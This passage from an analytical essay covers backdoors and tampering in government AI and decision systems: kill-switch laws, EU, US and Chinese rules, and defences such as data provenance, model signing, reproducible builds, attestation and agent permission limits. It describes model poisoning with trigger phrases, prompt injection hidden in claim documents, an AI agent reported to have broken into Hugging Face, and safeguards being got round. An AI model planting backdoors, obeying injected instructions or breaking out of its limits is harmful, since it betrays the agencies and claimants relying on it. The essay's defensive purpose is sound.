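The government would neither confirm nor deny any of this. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, describe hearings in which Apple had to leave the room for part of the argument. They also cite a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the notice exists. According to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple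 technical capability notice* (2026), it found that official confirmation would tell hostile parties little they did not know. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties aim for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has had for years. That fits the GCHQ principle against asking a provider for something fundamentally new, and Levy and Robinson mentioned cloud backups as a way round locked phones. But keeping that ability also means Apple cannot offer British users a safer design. Levy and Robinson asked companies not to remove useful access "where there's no real customer benefit", and protection from anyone who breaks into Apple's servers is plainly a benefit. Nearly two years of official silence are also hard to reconcile with their principle that transparency is essential.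 Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will. Withdrawing the feature left British users with weaker protection, but at least they can see the change.

### Switches in chips and models

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to support location checks, so that officials could detect smuggling. One method relies on the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in key and returns. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal must travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. Some researchers have gone further and proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh signed licence.

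Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, replied in August 2025 with a post headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Its security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure and help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say so, since Chinese regulators had just summoned it over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The objection is strong against remote licences, because whoever stole or blocked the signing key could stop every chip that depended on it. It is much weaker against location checks, which give nobody control over what a chip computes. Neither would be a backdoor if the buyer knowingly agreed to it.

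The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July, covers AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Their operators would have to be able to cut off users and shut the models down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". The company would carry out the order, so the government would hold no key of its own, much as in Levy and Robinson's scheme. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

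The bill's definition of an incident is both too narrow and too broad. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model, because it exempts structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. But a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model that disobeys its operator in any "high-stakes context", however little damage results. If the benefits agency's payment agent ran on a leading model and ignored one instruction, the Secretary could arguably order that model shut down for everybody.

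The switch also works only on the company's own servers. Someone who stole the weights could run them elsewhere, and only a control built into the chips might stop that.

### An override that everyone knows about

Suppose the benefits agency documents an override that stops all payments. Three officials hold the keys, any two of them must act together to use it, and every use is copied to a log outside their control. This override avoids the secrecy objection, and claimants and tribunals can find out when officials used it. It can also be used for recovery if it can restore the last approved version of the system. It remains exposed to theft, coercion and misuse by the state.

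Joint control reduces the risk of theft. If a thief has a 1% chance each year of getting any one key, and the thefts are independent, his chance of getting at least two of three is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Joint control also causes some delay. If each official is unreachable 5% of the time, at least two of the three will be available about 99% of the time, compared with 90% if there were only two officials and both had to agree.

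What the control can do matters at least as much. Someone who stole the power to approve claims could exploit it quietly for years, as Eddie Tipton did with his lottery code. If the stolen power only stopped payments, the thief could delay 2,000 decisions a day, but staff would notice almost at once and he could not pay himself anything. An override should therefore be able to stop or restore the system, but not to write individual decisions.

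Coercion is harder to deal with, because the calculation assumes that the three officials are independent. A minister who can dismiss all of them effectively holds every key. Giving one key to a court or an independent inspector would help, though it would slow the response to an emergency. Foreign suppliers pose the same problem, since a government that controls the manufacturer of a bus or a chip may control the product's switch.

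In June 2026 the US government showed that a state can have AI models shut off without any special switch. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours. Officials said that a tester had got round the safeguards in a way that enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. The think tank CEPA reports that the government lifted the order after several weeks, and says the shutdown hurt the people defending computer systems. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible but calls the order "standardless".

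Any rented model has such a switch, because the provider can always turn off its servers. Rejecting the Kill Switch Act would therefore leave the state with much of the same power and fewer rules for using it. The bill requires officials to verify compliance and report to Congress, but its safeguards for the company are weak. The company appeals first to the Secretary who gave the order. The order stays in force during the appeal, which counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company has two days to file, so the whole process could take a week. In that time, 14,000 claims would go undecided at an agency with no fallback. The company can also go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

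Openness is hardest to defend when a model is stolen. A thief who runs the weights on his own computer can delete any stop mechanism in the surrounding code, but a secret trigger trained into the weights might survive. The supplier could describe the trigger to the agency's security officer under seal and get the agency's formal consent. The trigger would then be secret from the thief without being a backdoor in the agency's system. But anyone who knew the trigger could also disable the agency's own copy, so the agency might reasonably refuse.

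### Where the two sides disagree

Levy and Robinson think that carefully designed access adds little risk, because providers can already betray their users, while Neumann and his co-authors expect the added complexity to create flaws that nobody foresees. Both groups ask for concrete designs that outsiders can examine, so evidence could narrow this engineering disagreement. They also disagree about what happens without access. Neumann and his co-authors point to the failed prediction of 1992, and Levy and Robinson to the trade in security flaws. The Carnegie Endowment's *Encryption Policy Key Takeaways* urges both sides to abandon the extreme positions that nobody should look for ways to provide access and that police cannot protect the public without access to everything.

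Evidence is less likely to settle how far to trust the state. Levy and Robinson rely on British oversight, in which a minister and a judge must both approve the use of the most intrusive powers. Their critics ask what happens when a government with weaker courts demands the same access, or when a government with good courts acts before explaining itself.

The two sides disagree less about public decision systems than about access to messages. In Levy and Robinson's scheme, the provider knows about the access and carries it out without the suspect's knowledge. The benefits agency is in the provider's position, so Levy and Robinson's principles do not support a backdoor hidden from the agency.

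## What laws and contracts forbid

Using a backdoor to steal from the benefits agency would be fraud or computer crime almost anywhere. Far fewer rules cover the earlier step of a supplier hiding the backdoor or failing to keep one out. The word "backdoor" does not appear in most of those rules, and several of the most relevant do not yet apply.

### European product rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The Act's main rule on tampering, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components).

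A claimant who hides instructions in a tenancy agreement and a stranger who publishes poisoned web pages are both unauthorised third parties, but the supplier is not. If the supplier trained the payment agent to favour one landlord, the agency's lawyers would have to rely on vaguer wording, such as the duty to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and "substantial modifications", which are unplanned changes that affect the system's compliance or purpose. It sets a minimum list of entries only for remote biometric identification, and the list includes the people who verified each match. The article does not require anyone to protect the log from administrators. Other articles require logs to be kept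 for at least six months, which is less than the 14 months that the SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already in service before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. An agency that switched on its system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years without meeting these duties.

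For most uses of this kind, the supplier assesses its own compliance and national authorities supervise. If one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Omnibus usually makes the EU's AI Office the supervisor, except for systems used in the administration of justice. The Office may enter premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep documents.

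The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connect to a network. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these products must protect data, commands, programs and configuration against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". Of the EU rules, this comes closest to integrity in the narrow sense. It applies to any change the user hasn't authorised, whether by the manufacturer or by outsiders. It also covers a model's weights, since they are stored data.

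However, this duty protects a product against alteration, and a backdoor trained into a system before delivery does not alter anything the user already had. The agency would do better to cite the requirement that products reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", since a manufacturer that planted a weakness knew about it. Manufacturers must also list their software components, but only the top-level ones, and the Act does not require them to list training data.

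The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, even in older products. Governments must consider compliance when they buy. This Act doesn't cover software that an agency writes for itself and never sells, but the AI Act still can. *Article 12*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the law, defines "provider" to include a public authority that develops an AI system for its own use.

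### A German clause on unwanted functions

German federal bodies buy IT on standard terms called EVB-IT. Under the terms for standard software, the supplier guarantees that the product contains no functions that endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the software, other systems or data through unwanted activity. The activities listed are sending data out, altering data or the program's logic, and bringing in data or extra functions. An activity is unwanted unless the customer asked for it in the specification, the supplier offered it with a concrete description of its effects, or the customer expressly authorised it.

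This clause is already in use and is better suited to backdoors than either EU regulation. It would cover the contractor's leftover testing aid, which let a developer approve claims without logging in, and the agency would not have to prove why it was there. An update channel would be acceptable if the supplier had described what it could do. Enforcement is weak because no inspector looks for unwanted functions, so the customer has to find one and then make a claim under the contract.

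### One banned developer and several frameworks

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, takes two different approaches. The first is a ban. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Contractors may not use such AI to perform defence contracts. The Secretary of Defense must also consider excluding other AI companies that he judges a risk, if they are based in or controlled from a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) or appear on certain government lists. He can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical work. The ban applies whether or not a model contains a backdoor.

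The other approach applies to every company that develops, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers insiders, data poisoning and adversarial tampering, and explicitly includes weights and training data. The Pentagon must then write the framework's requirements into its procurement rules, but the section sets no deadline. The Secretary must also weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required a department-wide policy by mid-June 2026 on threats such as model tampering and prompt injection, and a report to Congress by 31 August.

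Another provision, section 1533, covers the assessment of the models themselves. It called for an oversight team by June 2026 and requires a framework with testing procedures and security requirements by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). An analysis in Lawfare warns that this framework may focus less on safety than the statute suggests.

It is unclear who will check the contractors. Congress wanted section 1513 to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which rates contractors' security. The certification's second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessments a condition of many contracts, but the Pentagon suspended it in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. A bipartisan Senate bill would create new reporting requirements for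 large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026).

Civilian agencies follow procurement memoranda from the White House budget office. M-25-22, issued in April 2025, sets minimum requirements for buying AI. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers large language models and focuses mainly on truthfulness and political neutrality. Vendors must supply documents such as a model card, which typically summarises the training process, known risks and test scores. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors need not say where their training data came from or which third-party components they used. Vendors may also evaluate themselves, and agencies must amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

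Hickok is concerned about bias, but the same omissions matter for integrity, because a poisoned dataset or checkpoint would enter through those components. She expects the government's separate security authorisation for cloud services to catch ordinary vulnerabilities, but it would probably miss a backdoor in the weights.

### The 2026 national security memorandum

In June 2026 President Trump signed a directive to the armed forces, the intelligence services and other agencies with a national security role. The directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), requires them to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) links the memorandum to the Pentagon's dispute with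 Anthropic.

The wording covers more than backdoors, because it applies to what a supplier is able to do, even if the supplier never does it. It is also ambiguous, because "knowledge and approval" may qualify all the listed powers or only the power to modify. On the second reading, even a shutdown switch that the government knew about would break the policy. Agencies would also find it hard to apply the policy to rented models, which the provider can always switch off. The memorandum allows agencies to meet the policy through contract clauses, but a clause can only penalise a shutdown, not prevent it.

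As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. A single backdoor might not meet that test, though an agency could presumably end the contract on other grounds. Agency heads can also grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing and verification. A separate executive order, also from June, sets up a review of the most advanced models before release, but developers take part voluntarily.

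### China and the international norms

China's Global Initiative on Data Security, which foreign minister Wang Yi announced in September 2020, explicitly calls on providers not to install backdoors in their products to obtain users' data illegally or to control or manipulate their systems. It also asks states not to use companies to obtain data located in other countries without those countries' permission. The initiative is a political statement, so no court or inspector enforces it. The word "illegally" also leaves room for access that a national law permits.

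China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, forbids suppliers of network products and services to install malicious programs and requires them to fix security flaws, tell users and report to the authorities. Since September 2021, manufacturers have had to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Chinese law also requires network operators to assist the police and state security, and the National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work. A Chinese supplier may therefore be unable to promise a foreign agency that it would refuse such requests from its own government.

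Two international norms are addressed to states. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should protect the integrity of supply chains and seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report, but the norm is voluntary. In 2018 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent body of former officials and other experts, proposed that neither states nor anyone else should tamper with products in development or production if this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. The commission did not rule out governments altering a small number of devices for espionage or criminal investigations. Its norm would probably not cover a backdoor in one country's benefits system either, because the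 effect on the stability of cyberspace would be too small.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids or requires | Does it name backdoors? | Who checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resistance to outside tampering; measures against poisoning | No, but it names poisoning | Mostly the provider; national authorities or the AI Office | December 2027 or August 2028; older public systems by August 2030 |
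| EU AI Act, Article 12 | The same | Automatic logs | No | The same | The same |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products | Protection against changes the user has not authorised | No | Often the manufacturer; national authorities | December 2027; reporting since September 2026 |
| German EVB-IT clause | Suppliers under these contracts | No unwanted functions | In substance | The customer | Now |
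| Section 1532 | The Pentagon and its contractors | No AI from DeepSeek or High Flyer | No | The Pentagon | Since January 2026 |
| Sections 1512 and 1513 | The Pentagon; AI contractors once procurement rules change | Security policy and framework | No, but they name tampering; 1513 also names poisoning | Unsettled | Policy due June 2026; no date for contractors' duties |
| M-25-22 and M-26-04 | Civilian agencies, and vendors through contracts | Minimum purchasing terms; documentation of language models | No | Largely the vendor for language models | New contracts; older ones where practicable |
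| NSPM-11 | National security agencies | No supplier able to disable or secretly alter a system | In substance | The agencies | Since June 2026 |
| Global Initiative on Data Security | Nobody; addressed to states and companies | No backdoors for illegal access or control | Yes | Nobody | Since 2020 |
| Chinese Cybersecurity Law | Suppliers of network products and services in China | No malicious programs; duty to fix and report flaws | No | Chinese regulators | Since 2017 |
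| UN norm | Nobody; addressed to states | Prevention of harmful hidden functions | In substance | Nobody | Since 2015 |
| Global Commission norm | Nobody; addressed to states and others | No tampering that threatens cyberspace as a whole | In substance | Nobody | Since 2018 |

### Banning by origin or asking for evidence

A ban based on a supplier's origin can be applied without finding any fault in its system. This is an advantage against a supplier under secret orders from its government, which audits are least likely to expose. The ban is also quick and simple to apply. The Pentagon needed a list of names and 30 days, whereas its framework for assessing models may not be ready until 18 months after the act passed.

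The objection to such bans is that a system's country of origin is a poor predictor of tampering. Eddie Tipton, who rigged the Iowa lottery, worked for the American organisation that ran the draws, and the person who rewrote Grok's instructions had access at an American company. Poisoned web pages can reach a model trained in any country. A ban on named developers also leaves a gap when their weights are public. Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek, and an American firm that fine-tuned DeepSeek's model could argue that it developed the resulting model itself.

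Evidence requirements apply to all these cases. Requiring suppliers to document their data, control their staff's access and submit to tests will prevent some accidents and deter some insiders, wherever the supplier is based. But the evidence may be mere paperwork, as Hickok fears, and a careful liar may be able to produce the same file as an honest supplier. The requirements are also harder for small suppliers to afford, which could leave agencies dependent on a few large ones.

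Suppose public bodies buy 100 models, ten of them from suppliers that a hostile government can command. If 5% of those ten and 0.5% of the other 90 have backdoors, the expected number of models with backdoors is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. A ban that replaces the ten with ordinary models reduces it to 0.5. An evidence requirement that keeps out half of all models with backdoors does about as well, at 0.475. But if the requirement keeps out only a tenth of those with backdoors planted on a government's orders and half of the rest, the expected number is 0.45 + 0.225 = 0.675, and the ban is better. Using both the ban and the requirement reduces it to 0.25.

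The figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends mostly on how well the evidence exposes a supplier acting under orders. Present methods probably do this badly, so there is a reasonable case for excluding some suppliers as well as requiring evidence from all of them. Exclusion should depend on whether a government can secretly compel the supplier, not simply on where the supplier has its headquarters. This test would be awkward for allies too, since Britain can order a company to maintain access and forbid it to disclose the order.

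### Where the state exempts itself

The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly excludes products made exclusively for such purposes, as well as products designed to process classified information. EU product law therefore does not cover backdoors in purely military targeting systems, where they could kill people. Armies have their own security rules, which are often classified. EU law also lets governments hold defence suppliers to stricter requirements than the ordinary standard, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

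The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an intelligence service and a benefits agency use the same fraud model, the agency's use should remain covered by the AI Act. Many police systems will be harder to classify because national security and public security are difficult to tell apart in practice, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out.

Other rules bind suppliers much more tightly than the governments that buy from them. NSPM-11 targets companies and adversaries, so it does not clearly cover an official who has a hidden instruction added to a system. The memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties, but gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The privacy group EPIC calls its civil liberties assurances "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In Europe, each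 member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined under the Cyber Resilience Act.

A government can also order a supplier to include a hidden function. The supplier could argue that a state acting under a valid law is not an "unauthorised" third party under Article 15 of the AI Act. The German clause would still apply, because the customer never agreed to the function. A supplier under a secret order would have to break either the order or the contract, and would probably break the contract because the customer is unlikely to find out.

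### Proving that somebody meant it

If an auditor finds a trigger phrase in the payment agent, the supplier can reply that the model learned to respond to it by chance, as some unattacked models in the TrojAI programme did. A prosecutor would normally need to prove intent, as would anyone accusing the supplier of breaking China's initiative, which concerns backdoors installed for a purpose.

The German clause avoids this problem because its only test is whether the customer had agreed to the activity. But it may be too strict for language models. Nobody can list everything such a model might do, so an honest supplier could be in breach from the first day. The supplier would then refuse the clause or charge heavily for the risk.

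A contract could require the supplier to correct any undisclosed behaviour that gives someone influence over decisions, and to pay for the resulting losses up to a limit, whether or not anyone intended it. Termination for fraud, exclusion from future tenders and unlimited liability would require evidence of intent. Evidence that the supplier had discovered the behaviour and kept quiet would count.

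The supplier holds most of that evidence. The AI Act will require providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the documentation only has to describe the training data, not include it. The AI Office can order a company to preserve data and documents, but a dishonest supplier may have deleted them by then. The agency should therefore require the supplier, from the day the contract starts, to keep the training data, the record of who changed it and the intermediate versions of the model, with an independent party holding a copy. Few suppliers will hand over this material willingly, and a small agency may lack the bargaining power to insist.

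## Controlling data, models and changes

Suppose the benefits agency has persuaded its supplier to keep the training data and intermediate versions of the scoring model. Keeping them helps only if someone can later tell which data went into which model, and who changed either of them. In March the agency orders version 8 of the model, because rents have risen and version 7 now sends too many ordinary claims to caseworkers. A dozen people at the two organisations will handle the update before it goes into use, and any of them could tamper with it.

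Banerjee and Aarne divide the possible defences into four approaches, all of which they consider underdeveloped: securing the systems used to build and run a model, auditing its training data, auditing the model itself, and controlling it in use. In the last approach, staff and software monitor the deployed model and block suspicious actions.

### Where the data came from

The agency exports 400,000 past claims with their outcomes. The official who exports them signs the file, in line with *AI Data Security*, the 2025 guidance from US and allied agencies. Anyone who later corrects a claim adds a new signed entry to an append-only ledger. If an engineer at the supplier changes 300 outcomes from "error" to "no error" without adding an entry, the data will no longer match the ledger. If the database fails this check, the guidance advises aborting the training run, then auditing the whole database.

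A caseworker can still enter false outcomes before the export, but such provenance records show who entered them, which helps once somebody is suspicious.

The language model inside the payment agent is harder to trace, because its developer collected much of its training text from the web. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired address on the list and put poisoned pages there, often for about $1,000 and in one case for $60. Publishing a hash of each page with its address defeats this attack, because developers can discard any page that has changed. Hashes do not help if the page was already poisoned when the list's compiler first saved it. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. The guidance suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone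 has reviewed them.

### Screening the data

The supplier next runs software that looks for unusual or suspicious claims. The guidance calls such filtering "a best-effort endeavor", and Banerjee and Aarne's arithmetic shows why. They start from the finding that 250 planted documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to create a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

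Screening works better at the agency. An insider who needs to get 250 poisoned claims past a filter that catches 90% of them has to falsify 2,500 outcomes in a database that records his name each time. But if the filter wrongly rejects 1% of honest claims, it also discards about 4,000 of those. Many will come from households with unusual circumstances, so version 8 will learn less about such households.

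The guidance also suggests adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poisoned examples. The later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues cast serious doubt on this advice, since clean data gave little protection in one and strengthened a backdoor in the other. A better precaution is to plant known bad claims and see whether the filter catches them, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend as a test for sabotage of the filter.

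### A second person for every change

Few people should be able to alter the dataset, the filter or the live model, and nobody should be able to do so alone. At the agency, a colleague compares the proposed change with the current version, runs the tests and adds a second signature. The release program rejects any change without valid signatures from two different people. A rule like this would have stopped a lone employee from rewriting Grok's instructions, unless the employee could also rewrite the release program.

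Two-person approval fails if the two collude or the second signs without reading. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, so the release program also has to reject the director's signature if it is the only one. They also warn that many such controls slow people down. For instance, dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams makes an insider attack harder but may also produce worse filters.

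### What the signature on version 8 proves

When training ends, the supplier signs version 8. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The tool lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list. The agency checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and accepts the model only if they all match.

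The list should cover the templates and settings around the weights as well as the weights themselves. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when publishers sign only the weights, because attackers can still change the rest. Signing and checking the whole bundle prevents this. The agency's bundle therefore has to include the 0.80 threshold and the payment agent's instructions.

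A valid signature proves that files have not changed since somebody with the key signed them, but they may already have been compromised by then. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) notes that an insider can also alter a model between training and publication, and recommends signing at both points.

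Signatures on old model versions also remain valid. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an earlier signed version with a known weakness. The server therefore has to check that it is loading the right version as well as who signed it. It also has to refuse to start if the signature is missing, since the attacker could delete it. This lets the attacker stop the system, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. An agency with rents to pay would need a clean copy stored elsewhere to keep running if this happened.

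Checking a model takes little extra time if the agency does it during the download. Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140-gigabyte model as it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. He measured this on a single server with local storage, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

Publishers are further along in adopting model signing than users are. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. But Kliukovkin writes that checking a model's signature when a server downloads it is still a manual step. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality. A public buyer could require both that models are signed and that their signatures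 are checked.

### Thompson's compiler

The agency's payment rules are ordinary code, so officials can read them. The computer, however, runs a translation of that code into machine instructions, which a program called a compiler produces. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can add a backdoor that appears in nobody's source code:

1. He altered the compiler for the language C so that, whenever it translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed.
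2. The compiler was itself written in C, so he made it also recognise its own source and insert both alterations into the new copy.
3. He translated this version, installed it, and deleted both alterations from the source.

From then on, the compiler's source code showed neither alteration, but every compiler built from it contained both, and every login program those compilers built accepted his password. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same trick could add an exception to the agency's payment rules that nobody would find by reading them.

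*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) presents a test for hidden alterations in a compiler, using a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, the auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result differs from the suspect in its bytes but should behave as the source specifies. The auditor then uses this result to compile the same source again. If the suspect has no hidden alteration, the final output matches it bit for bit, because both were compiled from the same source by programs that behave the same way. A hidden alteration shows up as a difference. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC. The test fails if the second compiler has the same hidden alteration, and someone still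 has to read the source.

Reproducible builds apply the idea of independent rebuilding to everyday software. Several parties compile the same source code under recorded conditions and compare hashes of the results. This would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the company's program would not have matched an independent build from its clean source. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the operating system's testing version now blocks new packages that cannot be reproduced. Around that time, rebuilders had reproduced over 98% of the packages for Debian's next release, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

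### Why training is harder to repeat

This check does not yet work for large models, partly because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each sum rounds back to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. When thousands of processors add numbers in varying order, two training runs produce different results even if nobody has tampered with them, and every later step builds on the difference. A full record of each step would let an auditor follow a single run, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to become a bottleneck.

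There is also no efficient way yet to link a record of the training data cryptographically to the model trained on it, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). A supplier can therefore present a signed dataset and a signed model without being able to prove that the model was trained on that dataset.

Even compressing a model, a much simpler step, often goes unrecorded. People who run open language models on their own computers usually download a compressed copy, often made by a third party, which the developer's signature does not cover. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of these copies. None recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to repeat it exactly. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four collections, they reproduced seven of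 eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem. Repeating the compression reveals whether the person who made the copy tampered with it, but not whether the original model was already malicious.

The agency's scoring model is small enough to avoid most of these difficulties. The supplier can train it on one processor, with the claims in a fixed order and the random numbers generated from a published starting value. A university could then repeat the training and compare hashes. A match would show that nobody edited the weights after training. If the starting value came from a public source that the supplier did not control, the supplier also could not choose random numbers that hide a backdoor. But the hashes would still match if the training data had been poisoned, because the university would train on the same data.

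### Checking what the server is running

Version 8 now has valid signatures, but the agency also needs to know that its server is running that version, especially if a cloud company owns the server. Attestation provides evidence of this from the hardware. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control. A security chip combines these hashes in a register that software can add to but cannot rewrite. The agency sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the register's contents, so an attacker cannot replay an old answer. If the start-up software also hashes the model's weights, the register's contents will not match the expected value when someone has swapped them.

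In principle, attestation could also cover rented models, whose weights the agency cannot hash itself, if the provider published the expected values. Attestation does not reveal a backdoor in the approved software, and it may miss a change in memory after start-up. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a cloud company's technicians have.

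### What the payment agent may do

Since none of these checks can rule out a backdoor, the agency also limits what a corrupted agent could do. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from a Washington think tank, argues that most failures of agents are "authority failures", in which somebody let the agent do something it should never have been able to do. FDD gives no count to support "most", but it sensibly recommends giving each agent only the autonomy its task requires and starting the design from the outcomes that must never happen.

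The payment agent can therefore access only one claim at a time. It can pay only the amount calculated under the rules, and only to the account on file. It cannot edit claimant records, its own instructions, the logs or the backups. New tools also need two-person approval, because an add-on can contain a backdoor. FDD cites a security firm that found 824 harmful or unauthorised add-ons among about 10,700 on one marketplace for agents.

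These limits stop an injected instruction from redirecting the rent to a stranger's account, but the agent could still misuse its discretion, for example to favour one landlord.

### A log that exposes a deleted entry

An administrator who raises the threshold could also delete the log entry that records the change. In a hash-chained log, each entry has a check value calculated from its own text and the previous entry's check value. Deleting an entry means the next one's check value no longer matches. A simplified version of the calculation would convert the entry's text into a number, add 31 times the previous check value, and keep the last three digits.

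| Entry | Number for its text | Calculation | Check value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two officials approve version 8 | 412 | 31 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. An administrator raises the threshold to 0.95 | 87 | 31 × 412 + 87 = 12,859 | 859 |
| 3. Version 8 goes live | 530 | 31 × 859 + 530 = 27,159 | 159 |

If the administrator deletes entry 2, entry 3 follows entry 1. An auditor who recalculates entry 3's check value gets 31 × 412 + 530 = 13,302, which gives 302 instead of the recorded 159. A real log uses a cryptographic hash, so nobody can feasibly invent a replacement for entry 2 that matches the recorded check values.

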